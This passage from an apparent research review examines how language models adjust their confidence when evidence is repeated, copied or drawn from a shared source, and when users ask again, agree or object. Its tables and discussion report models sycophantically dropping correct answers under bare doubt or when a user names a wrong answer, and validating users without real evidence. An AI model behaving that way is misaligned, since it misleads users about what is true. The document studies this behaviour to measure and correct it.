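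These conditions form a paired test of the kind described in the previous section. Going from one path to five should leave confidence unchanged, and going from one study to five should raise it. The average probabilities for 200 claims were as follows:

| Model | One study, one path | One study, five paths | Five studies, five paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% |
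| Qwen3-8B | 85.0% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.2% | 71.7% | 79.6% |

Qwen3-1.7B would pass the invariance test, but only because it states about 90% whatever the evidence. Qwen3-4B double counts repeated evidence. Its confidence rises by 7.5 points when the same study appears five times, and by only 0.4 points more when there are five different studies. Additional studies move the other two models' confidence in the right direction, but repeating one study lowers it. This also violates the relation, and a test that checks only for increases would miss it.

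All four models seem to underrate independent evidence. If GPT-5-mini started at 50%, its stated confidence of 76.2% after one study implies a likelihood ratio of 3.2. Five independent studies of that strength should take it to 99.7%, but its stated confidence is 79.6%. Part of this shortfall could be reasonable if the studies might share errors.

The models' confidence does not follow their own count of the sources. When one study appeared five times, Qwen3-8B's count was five, yet its confidence fell. Qwen3-4B's count was zero instead of one, and its confidence rose. A model's source count therefore cannot replace a measurement of its confidence.

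Wang and colleagues also added a study that contradicts the claim. Repeating the supporting study then made both Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini more confident in the claim, but didn't change how often they judged it to be supported. Without opposing evidence, repetition had made GPT-5-mini less confident.

### Comparing confidence with the exact answer

These comparisons can show that confidence moved when it shouldn't have, but not how much another report from the same source should have counted. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, build cases in which the correct answer is known. An unknown fact is either 0 or 1, with a starting probability of 25%, 50% or 75%. Two sources each produce three reports, and each report is right 65% of the time. The researchers vary how strongly the errors in reports from the same source are correlated. At a correlation of 0,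 the reports err independently. At 1, they always agree, so the second and third add no information.

The prompt gives all these numbers and states which reports share a source, so a short program can calculate the correct probability, much as in the register example above. Shao and colleagues expressed the models' answers as the number of independent reports that would get the same weight as three agreeing reports from one source.

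| Correlation of errors within a source | Correct weight | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

In the last row, Claude Haiku 5.5 counts three copies almost as if they were three independent reports. If both sources point to 1 and the starting probability is 50%, the correct answer is 78%, but Haiku's weight corresponds to about 97%. Two open-weight models did worse in these cases, with weights of 3.38 for Qwen2.5-32B and 5.51 for Gemma-3-27B.

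Across 2,976 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each came within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but one or two. This shows that current models can handle dependent evidence correctly, at least if they know all the relevant numbers and have room to calculate. Both ran with reasoning at a low setting, while Haiku and the fourth model, GPT-6 Luna, ran without reasoning, so the gap may be due as much to reasoning as to the models themselves.

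Another experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers prompted the models not to show their reasoning, Haiku's average output shrank from 189 tokens to 15, and the number of its answers within 0.001 of the correct value fell from 375 to 75 out of 998.

GPT-6 Luna made the opposite mistake. Its most common answer was the starting probability, which ignores the reports. It would therefore do well on a test that only adds copies, as would a model that always states 90% confidence, because an answer that ignores the reports doesn't change when they are repeated.

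### Decisions to accept or reject a claim

Several other studies recorded whether a model accepted a claim but not how confident it was. We can't tell from their results how far confidence moved, because a small change in confidence can reverse a decision and a large one can leave it the same.

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) used software to find copied news in a sample of 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019. They matched 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy from another outlet. Most of this copying came through news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. The true share of copied articles is higher, because many of the matching articles were not in the sample.

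They then showed four models false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true or false. The claims came in reports from invented news outlets. Without a report, the models accepted almost none of the 80 claims. The table shows the share they accepted with different reports, including copies with a note saying they were all reprints of one wire story.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Ten identical copies | Three differently worded reports | Three copies with the note |
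|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

For the two smaller models, three copies of a report were far more persuasive than one. The increases for the two Gemini models were not statistically significant, but Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% of single reports, which left little room for an increase. When the models could answer "Unsure", three copies moved many answers from "Unsure" to "True". For example, phi4 answered "True" to 33% of claims after one report and 96% after three copies. Confidence therefore probably rose too, though the experiment didn't measure it.

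Ten copies persuaded the two smaller models less often than three copies did. Prompt length doesn't explain this for phi4, because three copies among seven unrelated reports still persuaded it 93% of the time. A tester who tried only ten copies would underestimate how often repetition can persuade these models.

The effect also depended on the apparent number of outlets. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. So Llama 3.2 seems to have responded to the variety of outlets rather than to repetition itself.

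*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) separates these possibilities more cleanly, using a benchmark of 500 scenarios in which models choose between two possible states based on conflicting reports. For Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report changed the share of choices for one state by 2.0 percentage points, and adding a second speaker who passed on the same observation changed it by 5.7. When the second speaker had a separate observation instead, the share changed by 58.7 points. This is close to what a good reasoner would do. A separate observation changed the share by 75.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 42.3 for GPT-6 Sol.

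However, a model may respond to independence in one setting and ignore it in another. In a different set of scenarios, which also varied the sources' track records and the quality of the evidence, independence shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points. In a related test, swapping the two sources' track records reversed all the model's choices, so track records may have left independence with little influence.

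### Recognizing a shared source without using it

Models can fail to account for a shared source even if they can identify it. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with medical research, where a single clinical trial often leads to several publications. In one example, the claim is that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. The model first gets the main report of a trial called STRIVE, then either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

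When asked directly which of the two was independent, GPT-5.5 answered correctly in all ten attempts. But when asked in separate conversations to combine the evidence, it marked the later STRIVE analysis as independent corroboration in all five attempts. The same happened with the two other medical claims in the main test of shared sources. The evidence covers few claims, and repeated attempts on one claim show only that the model's answer is stable.

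Krishna and colleagues chose not to use the model's numerical support score to define the error. A second publication from the same trial can report new details that justify a higher score, much as the second article based on the same register justified a small increase. Marking the publication as an independent study is wrong whether or not a higher score is justified. Their results therefore concern how the model classifies evidence and do not show that its confidence rose too far.

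A model can also appear to discount copies when it actually discounts everything that comes second. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied how twelve models combine an answer they already favor with one proposed by a tool, a user or another model. They describe the result as

log-odds after = w × log-odds before + effect of the message

Correct updating requires w = 1, but on arithmetic problems w was between 0.20 and 0.65 for the nine models for which the study reports it. The study measured the answers that the models adopted and the probabilities of those answers, not stated confidence. Several messages in a row also had less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

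Suppose a model's confidence follows this formula with w = 0.5, and the model treats every report as new. It starts at 50%, and a report with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises it to 80%. When a second report of the same strength arrives, the formula halves the current log-odds and then adds the report's log likelihood ratio. The odds go from 4 to √4 × 4 = 8, and the probability rises to 89%.

| Second report | Correct probability | This model's probability |
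|---|---|---|
| A copy | 80% | 89% |
| An independent report | 94% | 89% |

The model seems to give a copy less weight than a new report, but its stated confidence would be 89% in both cases. Only a test with an independent second report can show this.

### Exact copies and reworded copies

A reworded copy adds no more evidence than an exact one, but it is harder to recognize. Metales and colleagues had phi4 rewrite 200 news articles as a different newspaper might have written them. Their copy-detection software found none of the rewrites, but 92% of the reprints that had only been shortened and lightly edited.

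Rewording a repeated claim affects models differently. In the experiment with invented people, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the false claims after three identical copies and 100% after three differently worded reports. Llama 3.2 accepted 71% after identical copies but only 34% after differently worded reports. Krishna and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Naphade in which paraphrases of one piece of support could be more persuasive than separate supporting documents.

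Gemini's response isn't necessarily a mistake. Identical text from three outlets almost certainly has one origin, while three different wordings could come from three reporters, and the prompt had no information about their origin. The model's behavior is easier to judge when that information is included. With a note that the three wordings were rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 36% of the claims, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and phi4 still accepted 97% and 99%.

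Shao and colleagues tested stated probabilities in the same way, by replacing one report with an exact copy or a paraphrase of another. The prompt always identified the original. With this information, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol treated the copy and the paraphrase almost identically, and they changed their stated probabilities by the correct amount when the replacement was a new report.

### Whether it helps to state the shared source

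A model told that several reports have one source should give three copies exactly the same weight as one report. In the study of copied news, the note about the wire story did not produce this result in any model. It had little effect on Llama 3.2 and phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected, accepting 64% of the claims after one report without a note but none after three copies with the note. It also rejected all the true claims about invented people, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning against the story rather than as information about the number of sources.

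For some models, a table listing each report's original source reduced acceptance more than the note did. Acceptance was 49% with the table and 79% with the note for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 42% and 74% for Llama 3.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro again rejected nearly everything. A false note that the copies were independent did not significantly increase acceptance for any model, so the models did not simply believe any claim about provenance in the note.

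Telling a model how to combine evidence has sometimes worked better. Krishna and colleagues labeled each publication with its trial and told GPT-5.5 to combine the evidence by trial. On two further medical claims, the model had wrongly counted the second publication of the same trial as independent in four of five attempts. With the instruction, it never did, and it still recognized the separate trial as independent. Zhang and colleagues found that adding a rule for weighing evidence to an organized list of sources increased the effect of independence from 36 to 58 percentage points for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5.

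Counting each source only once can also make a model's probabilities less accurate, because later reports from the same source may contain some new information. Shao and colleagues told the models to use only the first report from each source. When later reports added nothing, this instruction reduced the mean squared error of Claude Haiku 5.5's probabilities from 0.031 to 0.001. When the reports' errors were independent, it raised the mean squared error from 0.014 to 0.043. Opus and Sol, which had been almost perfect without the instruction, followed it faithfully, and their error rose to about 0.044.

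A gentler note did almost no harm, but it reduced Haiku's double counting much less than the strict rule did. The note said that copies add nothing but different reports from one source may add something, and it warned against counting either too much or too little. According to Shao and colleagues, another 2026 paper, *Copies or Sources?* by Gao and colleagues, found that statements about sources could reduce models' response to distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds.

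A prompt that reduces double counting therefore needs a check that the model still responds to new evidence. Training a model to use provenance, which a later section covers, needs the same check. For the canal, a tester can compare the stated confidence that it opened in 1869 in three conversations:

| Second item in the conversation | Correct probability of 1869 |
|---|---|
| An unrelated article of the same length | 80% |
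| A reprint of the first article | 80% |
| An article based on an independent archive | 94% |

All three begin with the same article, and each gives the sources of its two items. The unrelated article controls for the added length. The tester should run the comparison with exact and reworded copies, and with different numbers of copies, because a model that handles one kind correctly may still double count another.

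## Asking again, agreeing and expressing doubt

A user can also respond to an answer without reporting what someone else said. After a model answers that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, the user might ask again, agree, express doubt without a reason ("I think that's wrong") or name another year. These messages contain little or no information about the canal. They are evidence only if people send them at different rates after right and wrong answers.

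### What each message is worth

Suppose users object to 60% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. An objection then has a likelihood ratio of 0.3 / 0.6 = 1/2. It halves the odds that 1869 is correct from 4 to 2, so confidence should fall from 80% to about 67%. A model that stays at 80% ignores this evidence. Dropping to 20% greatly exaggerates it, because that requires a likelihood ratio of 1/16, meaning that users who object to 60% of wrong answers would have to object to fewer than 4% of right ones.

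If objections are evidence about whether an answer is right, the lack of an objection is too. The same users don't object to 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. This gives a likelihood ratio of 1.75, so the lack of an objection should raise the model's confidence from 80% to 87.5%. At 80% confidence, the model should expect an objection 36% of the time, so its average confidence after the user's next turn should still be 80% (0.36 × 66.7% + 0.64 × 87.5%). A model that loses confidence after objections but never gains any when users move on will lose confidence on average, which can't happen under a correct updating rule.

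Agreement, unlike an objection, is evidence for the answer. If users confirm 40% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, a confirmation doubles the odds that the answer is right, which raises its probability from 80% to 89%. A neutral request to answer again is usually closer to no evidence, because people repeat questions for many reasons, such as wanting a shorter reply. A message that names another year, such as "I think it was 1896", counts against 1869, as any objection does, and also counts in favor of 1896.

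Real users seem to object less selectively than the user in this example. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) had a language model judge whether an assistant's position was correct, then compared how often users pushed back on correct and incorrect positions. The last two columns follow from its figures.

| Who pushed back, and when | Position judged correct | Position judged incorrect | Likelihood ratio | 80% becomes |
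|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users, after the assistant disagreed with them | 19.3% | 23.8% | 0.81 | 76% |
| Real users, after it agreed with them | 7.2% | 12.2% | 0.59 | 70% |
| Simulated users, after it disagreed with them | 21.1% | 48.8% | 0.43 | 63% |
| Simulated users, after it agreed with them | 16.2% | 58.1% | 0.28 | 53% |

The estimates depend on the judge. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged 150 of the disagreements, real users pushed back on 14% of correct positions and 27% of incorrect ones, so an objection would lower 80% confidence in a position to 67%. But under the original judge's labels, an objection from a simulated user is much stronger evidence that a position is wrong than one from a real user. A developer who used simulated users to decide how much a model should give way to objections would probably make it give way too much.

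### An objection sent to every answer

Most experiments on doubt send the same objection after every answer, right or wrong, so the objection is no evidence of whether the answer is right. Similarly, a contestant on "Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?" learns nothing from being asked "Is that your final answer?" if they know the host asks it whatever the answer is.

As with repeated questions, the model usually can't detect that its user is a script. Suppose that, before any objection, it assigns equal probability to a script that always objects and an ordinary user from the example above. An objection then has a probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 after a right answer and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 after a wrong one. The likelihood ratio is 0.81, so the model's confidence should be about 76%.

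Stating the protocol in the conversation, as described earlier, would justify requiring equal confidence after doubt or agreement too.

A message that names another answer can be evidence even if it follows a fixed script. Testers often use the answer key to pick a wrong alternative. A model given this information should treat "I think it was 1896" as evidence that 1896 is wrong, and become more confident in its own answer, 1869. The same message from an ordinary user would justify less confidence in 1869. An invariance relation therefore doesn't apply unless the tester chooses the named answer without regard to the truth and tells the model so.

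### How often doubt changes an answer

The best-known early study of doubt is the FlipFlop experiment in *Are You Sure?* by Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023). In 67,640 conversations, ten models did a classification task, received a challenge and then confirmed or changed their answers. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 points. They changed 27% of their answers after "Are you sure?" and 57% after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

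Every model changed its wrong answers more often than its right ones. GPT-4, for instance, changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. This suggests that the models had some information about which answers were doubtful. Accuracy fell anyway, because most of the answers were initially right and changing a wrong answer does not necessarily correct it.

Newer models differ widely, and no single score ranks them. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) challenged four models' answers to 200 mathematics and reasoning problems. The table shows how many answers were right.

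| Model | Before the challenge | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 right answers after the mild question and only 30 after the blunt contradiction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 9 after the mild question and 93 after the blunt contradiction. If the models were responding reasonably to evidence, the blunt contradiction should presumably have had at least as much effect as the mild question on both.

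Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found the same lack of agreement among eleven models, using a better control. They replayed each conversation without the user's objection and subtracted the share of answers that changed anyway. On 240 moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often than in the control when the user stated the opposite opinion, and 5 points more often when the user expressed a hedged doubt that named no verdict. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the figures were 13 and 22. Across ten of the models, the ranking of models under opinions was almost unrelated to their ranking under doubts, with an average correlation of −0.01. Opinions and doubts both had little effect on Claude Opus 5.

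The effects were much larger on questions where a model's repeated answers were nearly evenly split. Testers who use only easy questions will therefore underestimate the effect of doubt.

Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, which have a correct answer. When the user expressed doubt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often worked through the problem again, and most replies that showed new working ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any working, and when the user gave an opposing opinion, it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones. A single rate of changed answers would not distinguish these behaviors.

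The room to reason can decide whether a challenge helps or hurts. In an experiment by Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, Qwen3-4B answered multiple-choice questions immediately and then received an objection that gave no reason. With at most 96 tokens for its reply, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, the figures were 43.2% and 13.6%, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. If a is the accuracy before the objection, c the share of wrong answers corrected and k the share of right answers abandoned, then

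change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

The objection helps if a is below c / (c + k). With the longer replies, that threshold is 76%, and the model's accuracy was 66%.

Lee's objection followed every answer, so it gave the model no information about which answers were wrong. The improvement probably came from the reasoning, since the model hadn't reasoned before its first answer. The experiment has no run in which the model reasons for equally long without an objection, so it can't show whether the objection contributed anything.

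### What the user does and what answer the user names

Doubt often comes with an alternative answer, which makes it hard to tell which of the two changed the model's reply. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) compared objections that were identical except that some named an answer. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched it by 14 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model and the objection.

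Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, systematically separates a follow-up's speech act, such as asking again, agreeing or objecting, from any payload, meaning text that states an answer. Tran tested eight open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on five sets of short factual questions and one set of school mathematics problems, usually with 200 questions for each combination of model and set. Each model answered a question, received one of the follow-ups and answered again, stating its confidence both times.

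The most detailed results are for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions, of which it got 119 right and 81 wrong at first.

| Follow-up message | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong | Mean change in stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to answer again | 0 | 5 | −0.10 |
| "Again, briefly" | 4 | 12 | −0.01 |
| Agreement | 2 | 8 | −0.10 |
| Agreement that repeats the model's answer | 0 | 2 | −0.06 |
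| Doubt, no answer named | 12 | 71 | −0.16 |
| Right answer, without doubt | 57 | 10 | −0.08 |
| Right answer, with doubt | 65 | 15 | −0.15 |
| Wrong answer, without doubt | 1 | 77 | −0.14 |
| Wrong answer, with doubt | 0 | 30 | −0.17 |

Most of the answers that seemed to become wrong after the user expressed doubt and named the right answer are scoring errors. Apart from those errors, the model largely followed the answer the user gave. Removing the accusation from a message with the right answer reduced corrections only from 65 to 57.

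Tran concludes that the answer string, rather than the speech act, changes the model's answer. For correcting mistakes, this holds well beyond one model. In every full-sized combination that Tran kept, naming the right answer corrected at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing did. But doubt alone can also change answers, though it doesn't move them toward the truth. Doubt without an answer made Qwen2.5-7B lose 71 of its 119 right answers, nearly as many as a plainly stated wrong answer did.

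The request to answer again wasn't quite neutral either, because it included "Do not change your answer unless you are sure you were wrong." That instruction may explain why fewer answers changed after this request than after "Again, briefly."

A model that adopts answers the user names can still distinguish right ones from wrong ones. On the same trivia questions, Phi-4 corrected 50 errors when the user supplied the right answer and abandoned 8 right answers when the user argued for a wrong one. Llama-3-8B corrected 48 errors and abandoned 56 right answers. Phi-4 apparently recognized many correct answers that it had failed to produce.

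Asking again, by contrast, gave the model almost no useful information. Qwen2.5-7B still got 81 questions wrong after one request. Further requests up to the fifth turn corrected two of those answers, and a fresh conversation corrected none. Naming the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. These tests didn't invite the model to reason step by step, so they don't conflict with Lee's result.

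### The fall in stated confidence

Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell after every follow-up. Agreeing with its answer lowered confidence as much as asking again did, although agreement should raise confidence if it has any effect. A message containing the right answer also lowered confidence, even though accuracy rose from 0.595 to as much as 0.845.

The falls are large for this model, whose stated confidence averaged only about 0.28 on the first turn. On a single question, lowering confidence from 28% to 18% would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.56, so asking again had roughly the effect that a real objection should have. The average probably combines many questions with no change and some with large falls. In a pilot run, sequence likelihood rose but stated confidence did not on 172 of 200 questions, and stated confidence fell on only 51 of those 172.

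Tran attributes the fall mostly to the number of turns. That can't be the whole explanation, because "Again, briefly" also adds a turn but lowered confidence by only 0.01. Adding a placebo turn, as in the next section's tests, would help separate the effect of a longer conversation from the effect of a particular request.

The steady fall was also specific to Qwen2.5-7B, which showed it on all six sets of questions. No other model family did. Phi-4's stated confidence rose after all four of the main messages: asking again, agreement, and doubt with a right or a wrong answer. After agreement, confidence also rose in two other sizes of Qwen2.5, by 0.013 at 3 billion parameters and by 0.044 at 14 billion. Llama-3-8B's stated values clustered at zero and most of Qwen3-8B's could not be read, so Tran drew no conclusion from either.

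Tran had predicted, in a plan registered before the experiment, that stated confidence would rise when a user argued for a wrong answer, but it fell. Results also vary among newer models. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) found a small fall in Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence over five turns, but no significant change in that of GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### A changed answer and a kept answer

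Tran's figures compare the model's confidence in its first answer with its confidence in its next answer, even when the two answers differ. When asked to answer again, the model mostly gave the same answer. After an expression of doubt, it changed at least 83 of its 200 answers. The −0.16 therefore includes many comparisons of confidence in two different claims, and doesn't show how far confidence fell in the answers that the model kept.

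A change of answer and a change in confidence should be judged differently. If an objection has a likelihood ratio of 1/2, a model that starts at 80% confidence should keep its answer and lower its confidence to 67%. If there are only two possible answers, it should switch only if it started below 67%. A model that starts at 80% overreacts if it switches, or if it keeps its answer but states 40%. A test that checks only answers would miss the second error.

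A model's confidence in its final answer can also stay high no matter how often the answer changes, as it did in *Geometric Parrots*. *CRAwDAD* (2025), a study of debates between two models, found that confidence did not fall when a model defended its answer and often rose when its opponent persuaded it to change. A user who saw only the confidence score would not know that the model had changed its answer.

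Polite wording isn't a reliable sign of changed confidence. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classified 32,340 replies to users who disagreed. Models kept their original claim in 65% of the replies but validated the user in 85%. To learn whether a concession such as "You raise a good point" comes with lower confidence, a tester has to ask the model how confident it is in its original claim.

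### Criticism from an adviser of known accuracy

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tracked a model's confidence in its first choice, whether or not the model kept that choice. They also told the model how reliable the criticism was, so one can calculate the correct response.

In the main experiment, Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt then described advice from another model, whose stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first choice, opposed it or was blanked out. The second prompt either showed Gemma its first answer or hid it. Confidence was calculated from the probabilities of the two answer tokens, so these results don't directly concern stated confidence.

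On a question with two options, opposing advice from an adviser who is right 70% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 0.3 / 0.7. This advice should lower the model's confidence from 80% to 63%, so the model should keep its choice. In general, a model should switch only if its starting confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. The table compares this rule with what Gemma did when it couldn't see its first answer.

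| Stated accuracy of the opposing advice | Should switch if it started below | Switched more often than not if it started below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The 50% row is a test of doubt that carries no evidence, because an adviser who is right half the time is no better than chance, as the prompt stated. Gemma still tended to abandon choices it had rated up to 77% likely, as if the adviser were right 77% of the time. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it only about 10% too far.

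Showing the model its own earlier answer had the opposite effect. When the advice was blanked out, confidence was almost exactly correct with the answer hidden but 0.21 too high with it visible, although the prompt contained no new information about the city. Simple copying doesn't explain this, because the model rejected the earlier answer about three quarters of the time on an easy task where the researchers had replaced it with a wrong one. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a related effect in six newer models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

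The two errors can cancel. When the model received opposing advice, its confidence in its first answer was 0.30 too low if that answer was hidden, but only 0.09 too high if it was visible. A tester who ran only the visible version might conclude that the model handles criticism fairly well. Any test of doubt should also show the model's earlier answer in both runs, because if only one run shows it, the drift will include the effect of seeing it.

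### Four signals on one conversation

Besides stated confidence, Tran recorded three other signals on the same Qwen2.5-7B conversations: sequence likelihood, P(True) and the output of a probe. The probe was trained on first answers to predict correctness and then left unchanged. The table shows the mean changes after the follow-up.

| Follow-up | Stated confidence | Sequence likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
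|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to answer again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.007 |
| Agreement | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.002 |
| Doubt with a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.258 |
| Doubt with the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | −0.003 |

When a model is asked to answer again, its measured confidence may fall, rise or stay the same, depending on the signal used. Likelihood rises, probably because an answer already in the conversation is easy to repeat. The probe's score rose both for answers that stayed wrong and for answers that became right, so Tran interprets it as a sign that the model will keep its answer, not that the answer is true. On questions outside the probe's training data, this pattern held for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B but not for four other models.

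P(True) fell sharply when a user argued for a wrong answer. On the questions where the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one, it fell by 0.845 on average. The model gave the user's answer and then, when asked, rated it as probably false. This drop is sensible for a measure of correctness, because the new answer was wrong.

The choice of signal can also reverse a conclusion about calibration. After doubt with a wrong answer, the expected calibration error of stated confidence fell from 0.50 to 0.38, while that of likelihood rose from 0.23 to 0.41 and that of P(True) barely changed. The apparent improvement is misleading because stated confidence still averaged about 0.3 below accuracy. MTCal, a correction method covered later, works on likelihood, so its success would be little evidence about the stated confidence a user sees.

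Tran argues that signals which respond differently to the same messages cannot all estimate one underlying confidence, but the evidence supports a slightly weaker conclusion. A model could have a single internal estimate that each signal reflects with its own bias, and a follow-up might change the biases but not the estimate. Either way, one signal cannot be substituted for another, and treating any one of them as the model's confidence is unjustified without checking what changes it. The exact pattern in the table is specific to Qwen2.5-7B, though the signals also disagreed on the four other models that Tran compared.

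### Confidence as readiness to commit

One possible reason for the disagreement is that stated confidence partly measures something other than the probability of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. The models then chose whether to give each answer to a user or reply "I don't know". They hadn't known about this choice when they stated their confidence.

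Stated confidence predicted this later decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence scale, the difference in AUROC averaged 0.16. Calibrated token probabilities showed no reliable difference between predicting the decision and predicting correctness.

This gap could arise even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer below some level of confidence, its decisions are easy to predict from that confidence, while correctness also depends on information the model doesn't have. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49.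 The argument assumes that token probabilities capture nearly all of the model's information about correctness, which is less plausible for the models that reasoned first.

Measurements inside Gemma 4 are consistent with this account. Just after the model answered, a probe could predict its later decision with an AUROC of about 0.94, compared with 0.66 for correctness. Changing the model's internal activity along a direction associated with stated confidence also changed how often it withheld answers.

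On this account, a request to answer again might weaken a model's commitment to an answer without making the answer seem less likely to be true. This would fit Tran's finding that stated confidence fell by 0.10 while P(True) hardly moved. It fits less well with the model nearly always keeping its answer, and the explanation remains untested because Kumaran's experiment included no user who expressed doubt. A tester could check it by letting the model withhold its answer after each follow-up. If stated confidence falls and the model withholds more answers, while P(True) and accuracy stay the same, the fall in confidence reflects weaker commitment.

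Such a fall would still fail the invariance test, because a user will take it to mean that the canal is less likely to have opened in 1869.

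## Making the conversation longer

A conversation can also grow through turns unrelated to the question, without anyone repeating it, agreeing or objecting. To test whether length alone changes a model's confidence, a tester can ask how likely it is that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, add unrelated turns, and ask again. The two probabilities should match if the added text is irrelevant to the question given everything before it, and the model has equal room to reason each time.

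Different ways of lengthening a conversation raise different problems. A placebo turn may mention the canal without adding useful information, as in "Does the canal contain water?" "Yes." The user may instead begin with a long discussion of an unrelated topic, such as soup recipes. If the user asks the model to elaborate, the model writes most of the new text. The user can also spread the same facts over five messages instead of one.

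### A guessing game with accumulating hints

Zhang and colleagues built a test of placebo turns from two guessing games. One language model gave hints about a secret city or object, one per turn. Another model guessed the answer and judged whether any others still fitted the hints. The game ended when the guess was right and the guesser judged that no other answer fitted. The researchers kept only the games that reached this point, which covered 223 cities and 226 objects. In one game, the hints were that the city is in Asia, inland, tropical and in Southeast Asia, and the answer was Bogor in Indonesia.

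The researchers then replayed the transcripts to four open-weight models, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. After each hint, the model made a guess and the researchers measured its confidence in that guess in five ways. These included confidence stated directly, confidence stated after step-by-step reasoning, self-consistency, and P(True).

The fifth measure, P(Sufficient), is new. It is the probability the model assigns to "yes" when the researchers ask whether the hints alone are enough to conclude that its guess is the correct answer. If the model guesses Bogor after two hints, P(Sufficient) should still be low even if the guess happens to be right, because many other inland Asian cities fit those hints.

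Zhang and colleagues use two scores for whole conversations. The first, InfoECE, adapts expected calibration error to conversations of different lengths. It divides each turn's number by the length of its conversation, so that turn 2 of 4 and turn 5 of 10 both count as halfway. It then sorts the turns into B bins by this fraction:

InfoECE = (1/B) × sum over bins of |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

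Suppose a model's average confidence is 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% in the four quarters of its conversations, while its accuracy is 10%, 20%, 40% and 70%. The gaps are 50, 50, 40 and 20 points, which average to an InfoECE of 0.40. Because each quarter's averages combine many games, overconfidence in one game can cancel underconfidence in another.

The second score, Kendall's τ, measures whether confidence rises as hints accumulate. It compares every pair of turns in a conversation:

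τ = (pairs in which the later confidence is higher − pairs in which it is lower) / all pairs

Confidences of 60%, 70%, 65% and 90% form six pairs. Five rise and one falls, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A model whose confidence stays at 90% gets zero. But a model that adds five points on every turn, regardless of content, gets the maximum of 1, so τ can't show whether confidence rose because of new information or because the conversation got longer.

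The models were badly overconfident. With the direct request, the InfoECE of stated confidence was between 0.39 and 0.75 on the two games and two sets of quiz questions. Kendall's τ on the games ranged from −0.07 for the smaller Llama to 0.68 for the larger Qwen. For P(Sufficient), τ ranged from 0.39 to 0.84.

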